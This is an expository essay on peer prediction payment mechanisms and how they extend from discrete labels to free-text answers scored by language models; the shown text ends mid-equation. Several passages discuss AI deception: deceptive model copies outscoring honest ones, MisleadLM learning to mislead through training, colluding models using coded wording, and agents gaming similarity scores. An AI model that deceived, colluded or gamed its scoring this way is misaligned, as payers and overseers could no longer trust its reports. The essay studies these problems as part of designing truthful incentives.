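# Extending peer prediction from discrete labels to free-text AI outputs

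## Peer prediction when answers come from a short list

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people for answers that can't practically be checked. For example, a website may want honest restaurant ratings, or a teacher with thousands of online students may want them to grade one another's essays carefully. Checking each answer would take as much work as producing it, and sometimes there is no fact to check it against. The payer can instead compare each answer with what other people said about the same thing. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gave the field its name and showed how to make these comparisons so that people earn more by answering honestly. Most of the theory since then concerns answers from a short list, such as yes or no, or a grade from one to five. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu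 and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use a language model to extend the method to written reviews, and it builds directly on the short-list theory.

### Two raters and plain agreement

Two raters might label photographs by answering yes or no to the question "Does this picture show violence?" Each rater forms a private opinion of a picture, which is her *signal*, and submits an answer, which is her *report*. The report may differ from the signal. A *strategy* is a rule that turns signals into reports. The truthful strategy is to report the signal unchanged. Other strategies include always reporting yes and swapping yes and no. An *agent* is any person or language model that gives an answer and receives a score for it.

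Suppose the two signals on a picture have these joint probabilities:

| | Second rater sees yes | Second rater sees no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater sees yes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First rater sees no | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each rater sees yes half the time, and the two signals match on 80 per cent of pictures. This would happen if half of the pictures were violent and each rater, judging independently, were correct about 89 per cent of the time.

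The obvious scheme pays 1 when the two reports match and 0 when they do not. Honest raters then earn 0.8 a picture on average. If one rater is honest, the other can do no better than honesty, since saying yes to everything would earn her 0.5 and swapping the labels 0.2. A set of strategies is an *equilibrium* if no agent can gain by deviating alone, so honesty is an equilibrium under this scheme. But both raters saying yes to everything is also an equilibrium, and it pays more, because they always match and earn 1 without looking at the pictures. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) make this problem central in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, because in paid labelling a rater has no judgement to report unless she makes the effort to form one.

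### Subtracting the agreement that comes from habit

With one picture, a payer cannot tell two careful raters from two idle ones who both say yes, but with several pictures it is possible. In the simplest version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, both raters label picture A, the first also labels B, and the second also labels C. For A, the raters each gain 1 if their reports on A match and lose 1 if the first rater's report on B matches the second's report on C. B and C are unrelated, so a match between those reports can only come from chance or the raters' general habits.

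Honest raters match on A with probability 0.8 and across B and C with probability 0.5, so each earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Two raters who always say yes match every time, both on A and across B and C, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If only one of them always says yes and her peer is honest, she earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as does a rater who tosses a coin. Partial misreporting loses part of the payment. If a rater turns half of her noes into yeses while her peer stays honest, the match rate on A falls to 0.65 and the payment to 0.15. A rater who swaps the labels while her peer stays honest earns the least of these, 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

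If both raters swap labels, however, they match on A as often as honest raters do and earn the same 0.3, even though all their reports are wrong. Dasgupta and Ghosh have a partial solution. If there is any chance that each task goes to a trusted rater who reports honestly and is more accurate than a coin toss, then honest reporting with full effort is essentially the only equilibrium. The payer doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are.

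The scheme also discourages laziness. Looking at the pictures earns a positive amount and not looking earns zero, so the payer can multiply all payments by a constant until the difference makes up for the effort of looking. The tasks must be alike beforehand, so that B and C are a fair measure of chance. Raters must not know who their peer is, and each must be at least as accurate as a coin flip when she tries. Under these conditions, Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more.

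What honest raters earn depends on the mix of tasks. If each rater is right with probability *p*, an honest rater earns 2(2*p* − 1)² times the share of true yeses times the share of true noes. (The formula printed in the paper omits the factor of 2, but this doesn't affect its conclusions.) With the 89 per cent raters and an even mix, this gives the 0.3 above. If 95 per cent of the pictures are harmless, the same raters earn less than 0.06 a picture. The payer can scale payments up to compensate, but has to know roughly how uneven the mix is.

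### Turning a report into a forecast

The original method of Miller and colleagues is older and works with a single task. It addresses a problem with plain agreement that doesn't show up in the symmetric table above, which is that an agent with an unusual opinion expects to be outvoted. In their example, a product is good or bad with equal probability. A buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. A buyer who has a bad experience should think the product is probably bad, but the chance that the next buyer will report a good experience is still 0.54. If she is paid only for matching the next buyer's report, she will say her experience was good.

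The remedy is to convert the agent's report into a forecast of her peer's report and pay her for the forecast's accuracy instead of for matching. A report of "bad" becomes the forecast "54 per cent good, 46 per cent bad", and a report of "good" becomes "71 per cent good, 29 per cent bad". The payment, called the *log score*, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual report. The log score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster's expected score is highest only when her forecast equals her true belief. The buyer with the bad experience believes the 54–46 forecast. If she reports honestly, she expects 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69. If she says "good", she expects 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75. She therefore does best to be honest, even though her report will probably not match her peer's, and she need not do the arithmetic.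 Log scores are never positive, but the payer can add a constant to every payment without changing the incentives.

For this to work, each signal must lead to a different forecast, a condition that Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. If two signals led to the same forecast, no payment based on the forecast could distinguish them. This condition is mild. A more demanding one is that the payer must know the full joint distribution of signals in order to turn a report into the right forecast. The agents must also share that distribution, an assumption known as the *common prior*. If the payer's 54 per cent is wrong, or the agent thinks it is, the guarantee no longer applies.

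The method also gives the two raters a higher score for always saying yes than for being honest. It turns a report of yes into an 80 per cent forecast that the peer will say yes, and honest raters score −0.50 on average. If both always say yes, the forecast is still 80 per cent, so each scores ln 0.8 = −0.22, and this is again an equilibrium. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) notes this as a general defect of the original mechanism. The forecast is right for honest raters, but the mechanism keeps using it after they stop being honest. A better scoring rule would not have helped here. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 result by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings: with two agents, one task and two possible signals, any mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium and collects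 only the signals also has an uninformative equilibrium with higher scores.

### Doing without the known prior

There are two ways to avoid having to know the prior. One is to collect answers to many similar tasks and use them to learn which answers tend to occur together. The other is to ask each agent for a forecast along with her answer.

Dasgupta and Ghosh already take the first way for yes-or-no questions. Longer lists cause a difficulty. Suppose two graders mark essays from one to five. When one of them thinks an essay deserves a 1, the other becomes more likely than usual to give it a 1 and also more likely than usual to give it a 2. If only exact matches count, both gain by writing 1 whenever they mean 1 or 2. The Correlated Agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues removes the temptation. For every pair of labels *i* and *j* it uses the quantity

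Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*) P(*j*),

which is how much more often the pair occurs on a shared task than it would if the two signals were unrelated. Every pair with a positive Δ counts as agreement. The mechanism then pays for agreement on the shared task and subtracts agreement across different tasks, as before.

Honest agents score, on average, the sum of all the positive entries of Δ. Any other pair of strategies scores the sum of some selection of entries, which can't be larger. An agent who always gives the same label scores zero on average, because the selection is then made up of whole columns of Δ, and each column sums to zero. In the two-rater example, Δ is 0.15 where the labels match and −0.15 where they differ, so the positive entries add up to 0.3 and the mechanism is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

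Shnayder and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *informed truthfulness*, meaning that no strategy earns more than honesty and any strategy that ignores the signal earns strictly less. Other strategies can still tie with honesty. If "ape" and "monkey" go together with exactly the same other labels, an agent loses nothing by writing "ape" for both. Such ties are common. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 grading questions with at most five possible marks each. Exact matching was safe for about a third of the questions with three marks and for none of those with more. Correlated Agreement was safe for all of them, but distinguished every mark in only about half.

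The payer needs only the signs of Δ and can estimate them from the reports, using one half of the tasks to set the scoring for the other half. Because the estimates contain error, the mechanism guarantees only that, with high probability, no strategies earn more than a small epsilon above honest reporting. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) builds on this mechanism to reward participants who train a shared model together.

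Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, takes the second way and needs only one question. Each agent gives her own answer and estimates what percentage of the others will give each answer. Part of her payment is a log score for the estimate. The rest rewards her for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. This part is the logarithm of the answer's actual frequency divided by the geometric average of the predicted frequencies. If a large crowd of raters like the two above looks at one violent picture, about 89 per cent see yes and predict 80 per cent yes. The other 11 per cent see no and predict 20 per cent yes. The average prediction for yes is then 68 per cent, so a yes earns ln(0.89/0.68), or about 0.26. The same calculation gives about −0.73 for a no. On a harmless picture the two amounts are swapped. A rater who sees yes is 89 per cent sure that the picture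 is violent, so she expects about 0.15 from saying yes and −0.62 from saying no.

The Truth Serum uses the agents' own predictions in place of a prior. If the agents adopted another equilibrium, their predictions would shift too, which is how the Truth Serum avoids the original method's problem. Its drawbacks are practical. Prelec's proof assumes an infinite number of agents. Later versions work with small groups, but most lack a proof that honesty is the highest-paying equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues add that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and that forms for collecting forecasts are cumbersome.

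### Payment by mutual information

These mechanisms look like separate tricks. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, showed that they are versions of one idea, which is to pay each agent for the information that her report carries about her peer's. The standard measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other:

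I(X; Y) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) ln [ P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. For the two raters, a matching pair contributes ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.47 and a mismatched pair ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.92. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average to 0.19 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The log score gives the same number. Without a report, the best forecast of the peer is 50–50 and scores −0.69. With an honest report, the forecast scores −0.50, an improvement of 0.19. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the average gain in log score from seeing X when predicting Y always equals the mutual information between X and Y. So if the payer subtracts the score of the no-report forecast, the method of Miller and colleagues pays honest agents their mutual information. The Truth Serum's reward for surprisingly common answers is also a mutual information, between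 an agent's answer and the state of the crowd, given what one other agent knows. Dasgupta and Ghosh's 0.3 comes from a related formula, which adds up the absolute differences between P(*x*, *y*) and P(*x*)P(*y*) and halves the total.

What makes mutual information suitable for payment is the *data-processing inequality*. Let M(X) be any altered version of the signal X, where the alteration may involve chance but draws on no further knowledge of the task. Then

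I(M(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Someone who knows X could apply the alteration herself, so M(X) gives her no new information about Y. Her best forecast of Y from X is therefore at least as good, on average, as any forecast from M(X) alone. The average gain in log score from using a signal to forecast Y is the signal's mutual information with Y, so M(X) cannot have more mutual information with Y than X does. Every strategy is an alteration of this kind, so an agent paid by mutual information cannot gain by departing from her signal, whatever the other agents do. This is a stronger property than equilibrium. Her dishonesty also cannot raise anyone else's payment.

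The table compares the three payments in the two-rater example.

| Strategies | Plain agreement | Agreement minus chance | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| One honest, one turns half her noes into yeses | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One honest, one always says yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One honest, one swaps the labels | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.19 |
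| Both swap the labels | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Mutual information does not change when labels are swapped, even if only one rater swaps them, because a report that is always wrong predicts the peer as well as one that is always right. Some of this is unavoidable. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a mechanism with no knowledge of the prior cannot pay honesty strictly more than every joint relabelling. In a second world where every yes signal is a no and every no a yes, honest raters would submit exactly what swapping raters submit here, and swapping raters would submit what honest raters submit here. The mechanism receives only the reports, so if it paid honesty more in one world, it would pay swapping more in the other. Kong and Schoenebeck do not think this matters much in practice, since relabelling is risky, takes as much effort as honesty and gains nothing, and that seems right for yes-or-no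 answers.

The condition on M matters because the inequality only covers an agent who just alters her signal. It does not cover one who adds something else that her peer has also seen, apart from the signal the payer wants.

### What the short list supplies

Kong and Schoenebeck describe payment by mutual information as partly "wishful thinking", because the formula needs a joint distribution and the payer sees only reports. When answers come from a short list, the payer can estimate that distribution by counting how often each pair of reports occurs. Two labels make a table of four cells and five grades make 25, and after enough tasks the share of report pairs in each cell comes close to the true probability. The simplest form of Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem assumes infinitely many tasks. For Correlated Agreement, Shnayder and colleagues give a finite bound, which grows with the cube of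 the number of labels and with the inverse square of epsilon. Under that bound, a list ten times as long requires a thousand times as many tasks. Schoenebeck and Yu's method needs far fewer when the payer knows the general shape of the distribution. It can also handle continuous signals such as commuting times if, for example, the times follow a bell curve with unknown parameters.

The Truth Serum depends on the short list in another way, since an agent can write down a forecast over a few answers, such as "70 per cent will say yes." Lu and colleagues observe that both ways of avoiding the need for a known prior work best when the answers are categories or numbers. With richer answers, the joint structure is too complex to learn from reports, and an agent has no efficient way to state her forecast. Written reviews have both problems, because there are so many possible texts that hardly any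 will appear twice.

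## Signals, reports and truthfulness when the answer is a text

For a short list of *k* possible answers, the table of report pairs has *k*² cells, which a payer can fill in. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, texts of 100 words, and their table has 10⁸⁰⁰ cells. Most of these texts are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ texts would remain. Lu and colleagues tried their methods on two collections, and the larger has only 198,444 restaurant reviews, so in practice no pair of reviews will ever appear twice.

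The table then gives the same result whatever the agents write. Suppose two agents answer 1,000 tasks and every text is unique. Each text appears on one task in 1,000, and so does each pair of texts. The ratio in the mutual information formula is therefore 0.001/(0.001 × 0.001) = 1,000 on every task, and the estimate is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even if both agents typed random characters.

The theory still holds when the answers are texts. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. One of their example answer sets is all strings of fewer than 1,024 characters. That set has more than 10²¹⁵⁵ members, but it is finite, and the data-processing inequality holds for it just as it does for two labels. The payer has to find out which texts tend to occur together without counting how often they do, and Lu and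 colleagues use a language model for this. A prior question is what the agent's signal was and which texts would have been honest reports of it.

### What the agent is supposed to report

The simplest choice is to let the signal be a text too. In the model of Lu and colleagues, signals and reports come from the same set of texts, and the truthful strategy is to copy the signal unchanged. Qiu and colleagues do the same for language models. Each model has a private "personal answer", and it is honest if it submits that answer and deceptive if it submits any transformation of it. Read literally, this definition counts even replacing "large" with "big" as deceptive.

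Another choice is to treat the signal as a set of judgments. One of Lu and colleagues' scoring methods assumes a list of every claim a reviewer might make, such as "the experiments are too small", and treats each review as the subset of claims it contains, ignoring wording and order. This is a working approximation, and the same paper elsewhere treats a review as a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

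The signal can also be treated as a meaning that many wordings could express. An agent then has many truthful strategies, since any wording that conveys the meaning is truthful. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, divide a peer review into layers of language style, topic and critical judgments, and want the score to depend on the judgments. To get closer to this, they follow Lu and colleagues in having a language model rewrite both answers in a standard form before comparing them. Neither paper defines the meaning formally. In practice, the instructions to the rewriting model determine what counts as part of it, and Lu and colleagues say these instructions must balance keeping detail against extracting the essentials for each task.

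The three views disagree about things that writers do all the time:

| What the agent does | Signal is the intended text | Signal is a set of judgments | Signal is a meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords her answer | Misreport | Honest | Honest |
| Summarises it | Misreport | Honest if every judgment survives | Honest if the lost detail doesn't matter |
| Adds a hedge she doesn't believe | Misreport | Misreport only if the list separates "works" from "may work" | Misreport |
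| Leaves out a point | Misreport | Misreport | Misreport |
| States a guess as a fact | Honest if this is the answer she had in mind | Honest, unless the list records confidence | Misreport |

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, classify changes to a text by their effect on its information, which avoids asking what the author had in mind. A *degradation* removes information about the task and should lower the score. Their examples include deleting every other sentence and compressing an answer to a tenth of its length. A *manipulation*, such as rewording, hedging every claim or inflating every claim, is meant to raise the score without adding information, and the only requirement is that it should not succeed.

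This suits an evaluator who sees only texts. However, it treats a harmless paraphrase the same as an overclaim, and a scoring method passes the test if overclaiming leaves the score unchanged. The test is therefore too weak for a payer who wants to know how sure the agent is.

### Independent answers and distinct beliefs

The text methods borrow from the theory of discrete labels the assumption that answers are independent once the task is fixed, so any resemblance between them comes from the task. Lu and colleagues also borrow the assumption that all agents draw their signals from the same distribution, which is hard to believe when a novice and an expert review the same paper. The two papers led by Xu make only the first of these assumptions.

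When agents label photographs, it is fairly clear what the task is, but a writer also brings a vocabulary, an education and everything she has read. Lu and colleagues therefore define the item under review broadly, as whatever suffices for an agent to form her judgments, including the relevant background knowledge. This makes independence more plausible, but it also counts agreement about the background as agreement about the item. For example, two reviews that both explain what a neural network is would count as sharing information about the paper. If the background is left outside the task, agents who share it are not independent. Language models trained on much the same text are an obvious case.

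The other assumption is stochastic relevance, which requires different signals to imply different beliefs about the peer. If signals are exact texts, a diner who would write "the soup was cold" must expect a different next review from one who would write "the soup wasn't warm". The assumption is false if they expect the same review. Their expectations may differ because one phrase is more common among a certain kind of customer, but then the payment rewards the phrase. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof that honesty strictly beats everything except relabelling needs a stronger condition, that the prior be "fine-grained". Schoenebeck and Yu explain this as meaning, roughly, that no two signals are different names for the same signal, so treating paraphrases as separate signals violates it.

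A cleverer payment rule of the usual kind would not help. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, ask when a mechanism can make honesty strictly better than every other strategy for an agent whose peers are honest. They mainly consider mechanisms that pay for each report separately, as nearly all known ones do. Suppose the truthful report differs between two situations, but the agent's belief about her peers' reports and the overall frequencies of those reports are the same in both. Her expected payment depends only on what she submits and what she believes about her peers' reports. So whichever of the two reports earns more in one situation also earns more in the other, and in at least one of them she has no strict reason to be honest.

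This is harmless for paraphrases, because the payer doesn't mind which one she gets. It is a problem when the reports differ in substance. For example, a reviewer might check a lemma in an appendix that nobody else will read. She expects the same reviews from her peers whether the lemma is right or wrong, unless such errors tend to accompany faults that the others would notice. Payments based on those reviews then give her no strict incentive to report what she found, even though it may be the most useful thing in her review.

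### Skimming and careful reading

A payer usually wants agents to work for their signals as well as report them. In Kong and Schoenebeck's model, an agent either makes full effort and gets the signal, or makes no effort and gets something unrelated to what anyone else gets. Two levels of effort are too few for written answers, since someone who skims a paper can still write a plausible review.

Lu and colleagues use a three-level *hierarchical effort model* from later work by Kong and Schoenebeck. High effort gives the agent a signal *X*. Low effort costs less and gives her *f*(*X*), where *f* is a fixed function, so the low-effort signal is part of the high-effort one. No effort costs nothing and gives an empty signal. In their example, a low-effort reviewer notices only how well the paper is written, while a high-effort reviewer can also judge the novelty of the idea, the soundness of the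 method and the experiments.

Suppose a careful reviewer forms only two opinions, whether the writing is clear and whether the method is sound. Suppose also that the two opinions are independent, and that each agrees with a careful peer's as often as the two raters of photographs agreed. Two careful reviewers then share 0.193 nats of information on each point, or 0.385 in all. A skimmer who judges only the writing shares 0.193 with a careful peer, and someone who reads nothing shares zero. By the data-processing inequality, no choice of *f* would put the skimmer ahead of the careful reader. As with the photographs, the payer can scale up the payments to cover the extra work.

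In a special case, the low-effort signal depends only on a *synopsis*, meaning public material such as the paper's abstract. A payer who has the abstract can then work out what a skimmer would know, and one of Lu and colleagues' scoring methods uses this.

The model fits poorly if a signal is a text. A skimmer might praise the theorem announced in the abstract, while a careful reader finds that the theorem is false and writes only about that. Nobody could derive the skimmer's review from the careful reader's, because the careful reader's review doesn't contain the praise. The model works better if the signal is everything the careful reader noticed, including her first impression. But then a truthful report would have to include all of it, which few useful reviews do.

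Language models cause a further difficulty because a reviewer can give the paper to a model and submit what it writes. Lu and colleagues point out that such a review doesn't depend only on the reviewer's own signal, since the model also received the paper. They therefore can't treat the review as a misreport of that signal. They use machine-written reviews in their experiments as examples of lower quality, but their theory doesn't cover them.

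In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared models using an ordering from the statistician David Blackwell instead of effort. Model H is more informative than model L if L's answers could be produced by passing H's through a random process that has no access to the task. Unlike a fixed function *f*, a random process allows for noise. But the ordering leaves many pairs of models unranked. For example, if one model is good at finding statistical errors and another at drawing on the earlier literature, neither one's answers can be turned into the other's.

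### Swapped labels, codes and conventions

There is one way to swap two labels and 119 ways to rearrange five. For texts, the number of one-to-one replacements is too large to write down. Kong and Schoenebeck's result on joint relabelling also applies to these replacements, so a payer can rule them out only if she knows something about the prior.

Zheng and colleagues work out what the payer must know to stop a single agent from relabelling her reports while her peers stay honest. Suppose the possible reports are "high" and "low", and the payer sees one agent's reports with the labels removed. One of the two unlabelled reports comes with a "high" from the agent's peer 80 per cent of the time, and the other only 20 per cent of the time. If the payer knows that agents tend to agree, she can tell that the first report is "high". If agents might instead tend to disagree, she can't tell, and no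 mechanism can make honesty strictly best in both cases. The result holds for every kind of payment rule, provided that agents use the same strategy on all tasks.

The usual justification for that proviso is that the payer can shuffle the tasks so that agents can't tell them apart. But even after shuffling, an agent can tell a question about tax law from one about a poem, and could be honest about one and evasive about the other. However, Zheng and colleagues prove that mechanisms that pay for each report separately can elicit exactly the same things with or without the proviso.

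Text makes relabelling easier to catch in one respect. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) calls a prior *signal-asymmetric* if, roughly, relabelling the signals would change it, so that lying can look different from honesty. Ordinary prose is very asymmetric. An agent who swapped "delicious" and "disgusting" throughout her restaurant reviews would describe diners who come back every week for disgusting food. A payer who knows English would notice the swap, and a scoring method built on a language model might also detect it.

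Replacements that still read as normal prose are harder to detect. Two agents could agree to open a review with "Overall" if the paper is bad and "In general" if it is good, and fill the rest with platitudes. A method that learns from the reports which texts go together would learn this code too. Conventions can create similar codes less deliberately. For example, referees in some field may write "interesting" when they mean "weak". A payer from that field understands the word as they do, so they have told her the truth, but the same reviews would mislead an outsider. Whether a text is honest therefore depends partly on who will read it, and defining honesty as copying one's signal leaves the reader out.

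Reversed verdicts show how much scoring relies in practice on the ordinary meaning of words. One of the degradations in *Scoring Rules!*, the "opinion flip", changes a review's recommendation from accept to reject but keeps its structure and vocabulary. Xu and colleagues require the score to fall. But someone who knew that every review had been flipped could flip them back, so in theory the reviews have lost little or no mutual information, and the data-processing inequality does not guarantee a lower score. If the score does fall, it must be because the scoring model interprets the words in their usual sense.

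Kong and Schoenebeck's reasons for not worrying about relabelling hold for strangers who can't talk to each other, but copies of one language model may share a habit without arranging it. In one test, Qiu and colleagues instructed some of four copies of a model to deceive, and the deceptive copies outscored the honest ones once they made up half the group. This is not strictly relabelling, because the deceptive answers need not have been one-to-one replacements of honest ones. Scoring with a much smaller model worked better, but Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

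### What a language model could be honest about

We can naturally think of a person's signal as the opinion she holds before she writes. The equivalent is less clear for a language model, which produces an answer by sampling one token at a time from a probability distribution.

Qiu and colleagues use a model's personal answer as its signal. Typical responses in their experiments are 300 to 1,000 words long and include the reasoning as well as the conclusion. The researchers say their method gives models an incentive to report their beliefs "as is", which treats a model's personal answer as its belief. The experiments do not fit this assumption easily, because a model instructed to deceive writes a misleading answer directly, and nobody observes the personal answer it has supposedly altered.

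Qiu and colleagues also test MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead through training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. If a model's personal answer is the one it gives by default, then MisleadLM's misleading answers are its personal answers and count as honest. Qiu and colleagues instead class the model as deceptive and use the model it was trained from as its honest counterpart. The comparison is sensible, but it relies on a standard of honesty that isn't in the formal definition.

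A second possibility is that the signal is the whole distribution over answers. Xu and colleagues (2024) represent a model as a rule that assigns each task a distribution over responses, and each answer is a draw from that distribution. There is no private signal behind the draw, so a model in this setup can't be honest or dishonest, only more or less informative. This is enough for a benchmark, but a single answer can leave out much of the distribution. If a model gives one diagnosis in 60 per cent of its draws and another in 40 per cent, it may state either one with complete confidence in a single answer.

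The payer might want the agent's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world. Zheng and colleagues show that this is difficult to elicit. Suppose that a paper may be sound, slightly flawed or fatally flawed. Two agents judge it independently, and the payer is unsure how their signals depend on its true state. If she pays for each report separately, she can't give an agent a strict incentive to report only the probability of a fatal flaw or only the expected severity. Both quantities are linear in the agent's probabilities, and she can strictly incentivize reports of linear quantities only if they determine the entire belief. In this example, she would need two of the three probabilities. With only two possible states, one probability is enough because it determines the other.

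The peers' reports must also carry enough information about the state. If the peers' signals have the same distribution for slight and fatal flaws, the payer can't use their reports to check whether an agent has divided her probability honestly between the two. In general, the distributions of the peers' signals in the different states must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. If the payer knows the prior probability of each state, this condition is also sufficient, and a mechanism that Kong and Schoenebeck published in 2018 elicits the full belief.

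These results concern numerical reports, so they do not rule out honest hedging in prose. But "the paper is probably sound" conveys less than even one of the three probabilities. The methods of Lu, Qiu and Xu and their colleagues score texts like this one without eliciting the belief behind them. If a model has detected the fatal flaw but never mentions it in the answers it samples, the payer cannot distinguish its reports from those of a model that missed the flaw.

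## Comparing texts by word overlap, embeddings and clusters

A payer who can't count how often two texts occur together can instead measure how similar they are. The most direct way to extend the short-list mechanisms is to replace the check for matching labels with a similarity score and leave the rest of the payment unchanged. Researchers already use several such scores to compare machine-written translations and summaries with human-written versions. The scores correlate to some degree with human ratings of ordinary text, but a payer can't infer from this what happens when writers are paid according to the scores.

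### From shared words to vectors

BLEU and ROUGE compare two texts by their shared *n-grams*, or runs of *n* consecutive words (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022, *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*). BLEU, a score for translations, starts from precision, the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in the reference text. It usually averages this share over runs of one to four words and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, a score for summaries, emphasises recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the text contains. Many versions of ROUGE combine precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

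Suppose a peer writes "the drug is not safe" and an agent writes "the drug is safe". All four of the agent's words occur in the peer's sentence, so precision is 1. Four of the peer's five words occur in the agent's sentence, so recall is 0.8, and the combined score is 0.89. An agent who agreed with the peer but wrote "this medicine causes serious harm" would share no words with the peer's sentence and score 0.

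BERTScore handles synonyms better. A language model called BERT turns each token into an *embedding*, a vector of several hundred numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. Words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. BERTScore pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, averages these similarities in both directions, and combines the two averages as ROUGE does. "Medicine" can now count as a close match for "drug", but "not" is still only one token in five. If the four shared words had a similarity of 0.95 with their counterparts and "not" had 0.6 with its nearest match, the two contradictory sentences would score 0.91.

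A *sentence embedding* is a single vector for a whole text, so comparing two texts takes only one cosine. The vector combines the text's topic with its claims about that topic. For example, if it has a coordinate of 4 for the drug under discussion and a coordinate of 1 for "safe" or −1 for "not safe", the cosine between the two opposite verdicts is (16 − 1)/17 = 0.88. Embedding models differ in how much a "not" changes the vector, so a payer would need to test hers.

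### Paying for similarity

The natural payment is the report's similarity to the peer answer minus its average similarity to unrelated answers. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues call such scores contrastive and point out that the subtraction discounts phrases common to answers on every task. As in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, an agent who submits the same text for every task earns zero on average, whichever similarity measure is used.

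Honesty needs more than this. If all vectors have length one, cosine similarity is just the dot product, and an agent with signal *x* who submits a text with vector *r* expects to earn

*r* · (E[*y* | *x*] − *m*),

where E[*y* | *x*] is the average peer vector she expects and *m* is the average vector over all tasks. The payment is highest when *r* points in the same direction as the difference in brackets. Honesty is therefore always optimal only if every honest text happens to point from the overall average towards the average answer its author expects from a peer. Nothing in the training of an embedding model ensures this. Correlated Agreement doesn't have this problem, because it takes its table of agreeing labels from how often the labels occur together.

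The drug example shows what can go wrong. Suppose reviewers call 80 per cent of drugs safe. A reviewer who thinks a drug is unsafe expects a peer to agree with probability 0.4, and one who thinks it is safe expects agreement with probability 0.85. Each drug has its own topic coordinate, so answers about different drugs resemble each other only in their verdicts. A reviewer can also discuss the drug without giving a verdict, which makes her verdict coordinate zero. If her peer is honest, she expects to earn:

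| What she writes | If she thinks the drug is unsafe | If she thinks the drug is safe |
|---|---|---|
| "Not safe" | 0.965 | 0.935 |
| No verdict | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| "Safe" | 0.918 | 0.947 |

Almost all of the payment is for naming the right drug, and both reviewers earn the most by leaving out the verdict, the only thing the payer wanted to know. Leaving it out moves the text towards the average of the likely peer answers, in which the opposing verdicts partly cancel. If both reviewers do this, each earns 1, compared with an average of 0.951 for honest pairs, and neither can earn more by going back to honest reporting.

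An agent submits a text rather than a vector, but she can search for a text with a suitable vector. She could, for example, have a language model write several plausible peer answers and many drafts of her own, then submit the draft with the highest average similarity to those answers. Deutsch and colleagues show that this kind of search works well on scores that rate a translation without a reference text, which a writer can compute herself. Picking the highest-scoring of several German-to-English translations raised one such score 38 per cent above that of the best system from a 2019 competition. Outputs optimised in this way were often average or worse by reference-based measures. In peer prediction, the agent can't see the peer's answer, which makes the search less exact but still possible.

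### What is known about numerical answers

Theorists had already found the pull towards the average in simpler settings. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, study payments that fall as the distance between two reports grows. In one example, two people transcribe speech and are paid more when fewer single-character edits separate their transcripts. They prove that such a payment has a strict equilibrium in which agents report only their *common knowledge*, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on. Someone who recognises a woodcock in a picture may type "bird" in case her peer doesn't know the species. Waggoner and Chen also prove that no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium with more specific answers unless it makes assumptions about the agents' information.

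This pull is easy to calculate when graders are scored by the squared distance between their reports. Suppose essays average 70 points, a grader thinks this one deserves 80, and she expects her peer to think 75. Her best report is whatever she expects her peer to report, which is 75 if he is honest. But if he moves his report toward the average in the same way, she should expect 72.5, and if he also accounts for her doing so, 71.25. Repeating this reasoning leads to 70, the average both of them knew before reading the essay. Waggoner and Chen prove that, with squared distance, this reasoning always converges to the average implied by common knowledge.

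Subtracting the distance to an unrelated answer replaces this problem with the opposite one. The grader's expected payment becomes

E[−(*r* − *y*)² + (*r* − *y*′)²] = 2*r*(75 − 70) + a constant,

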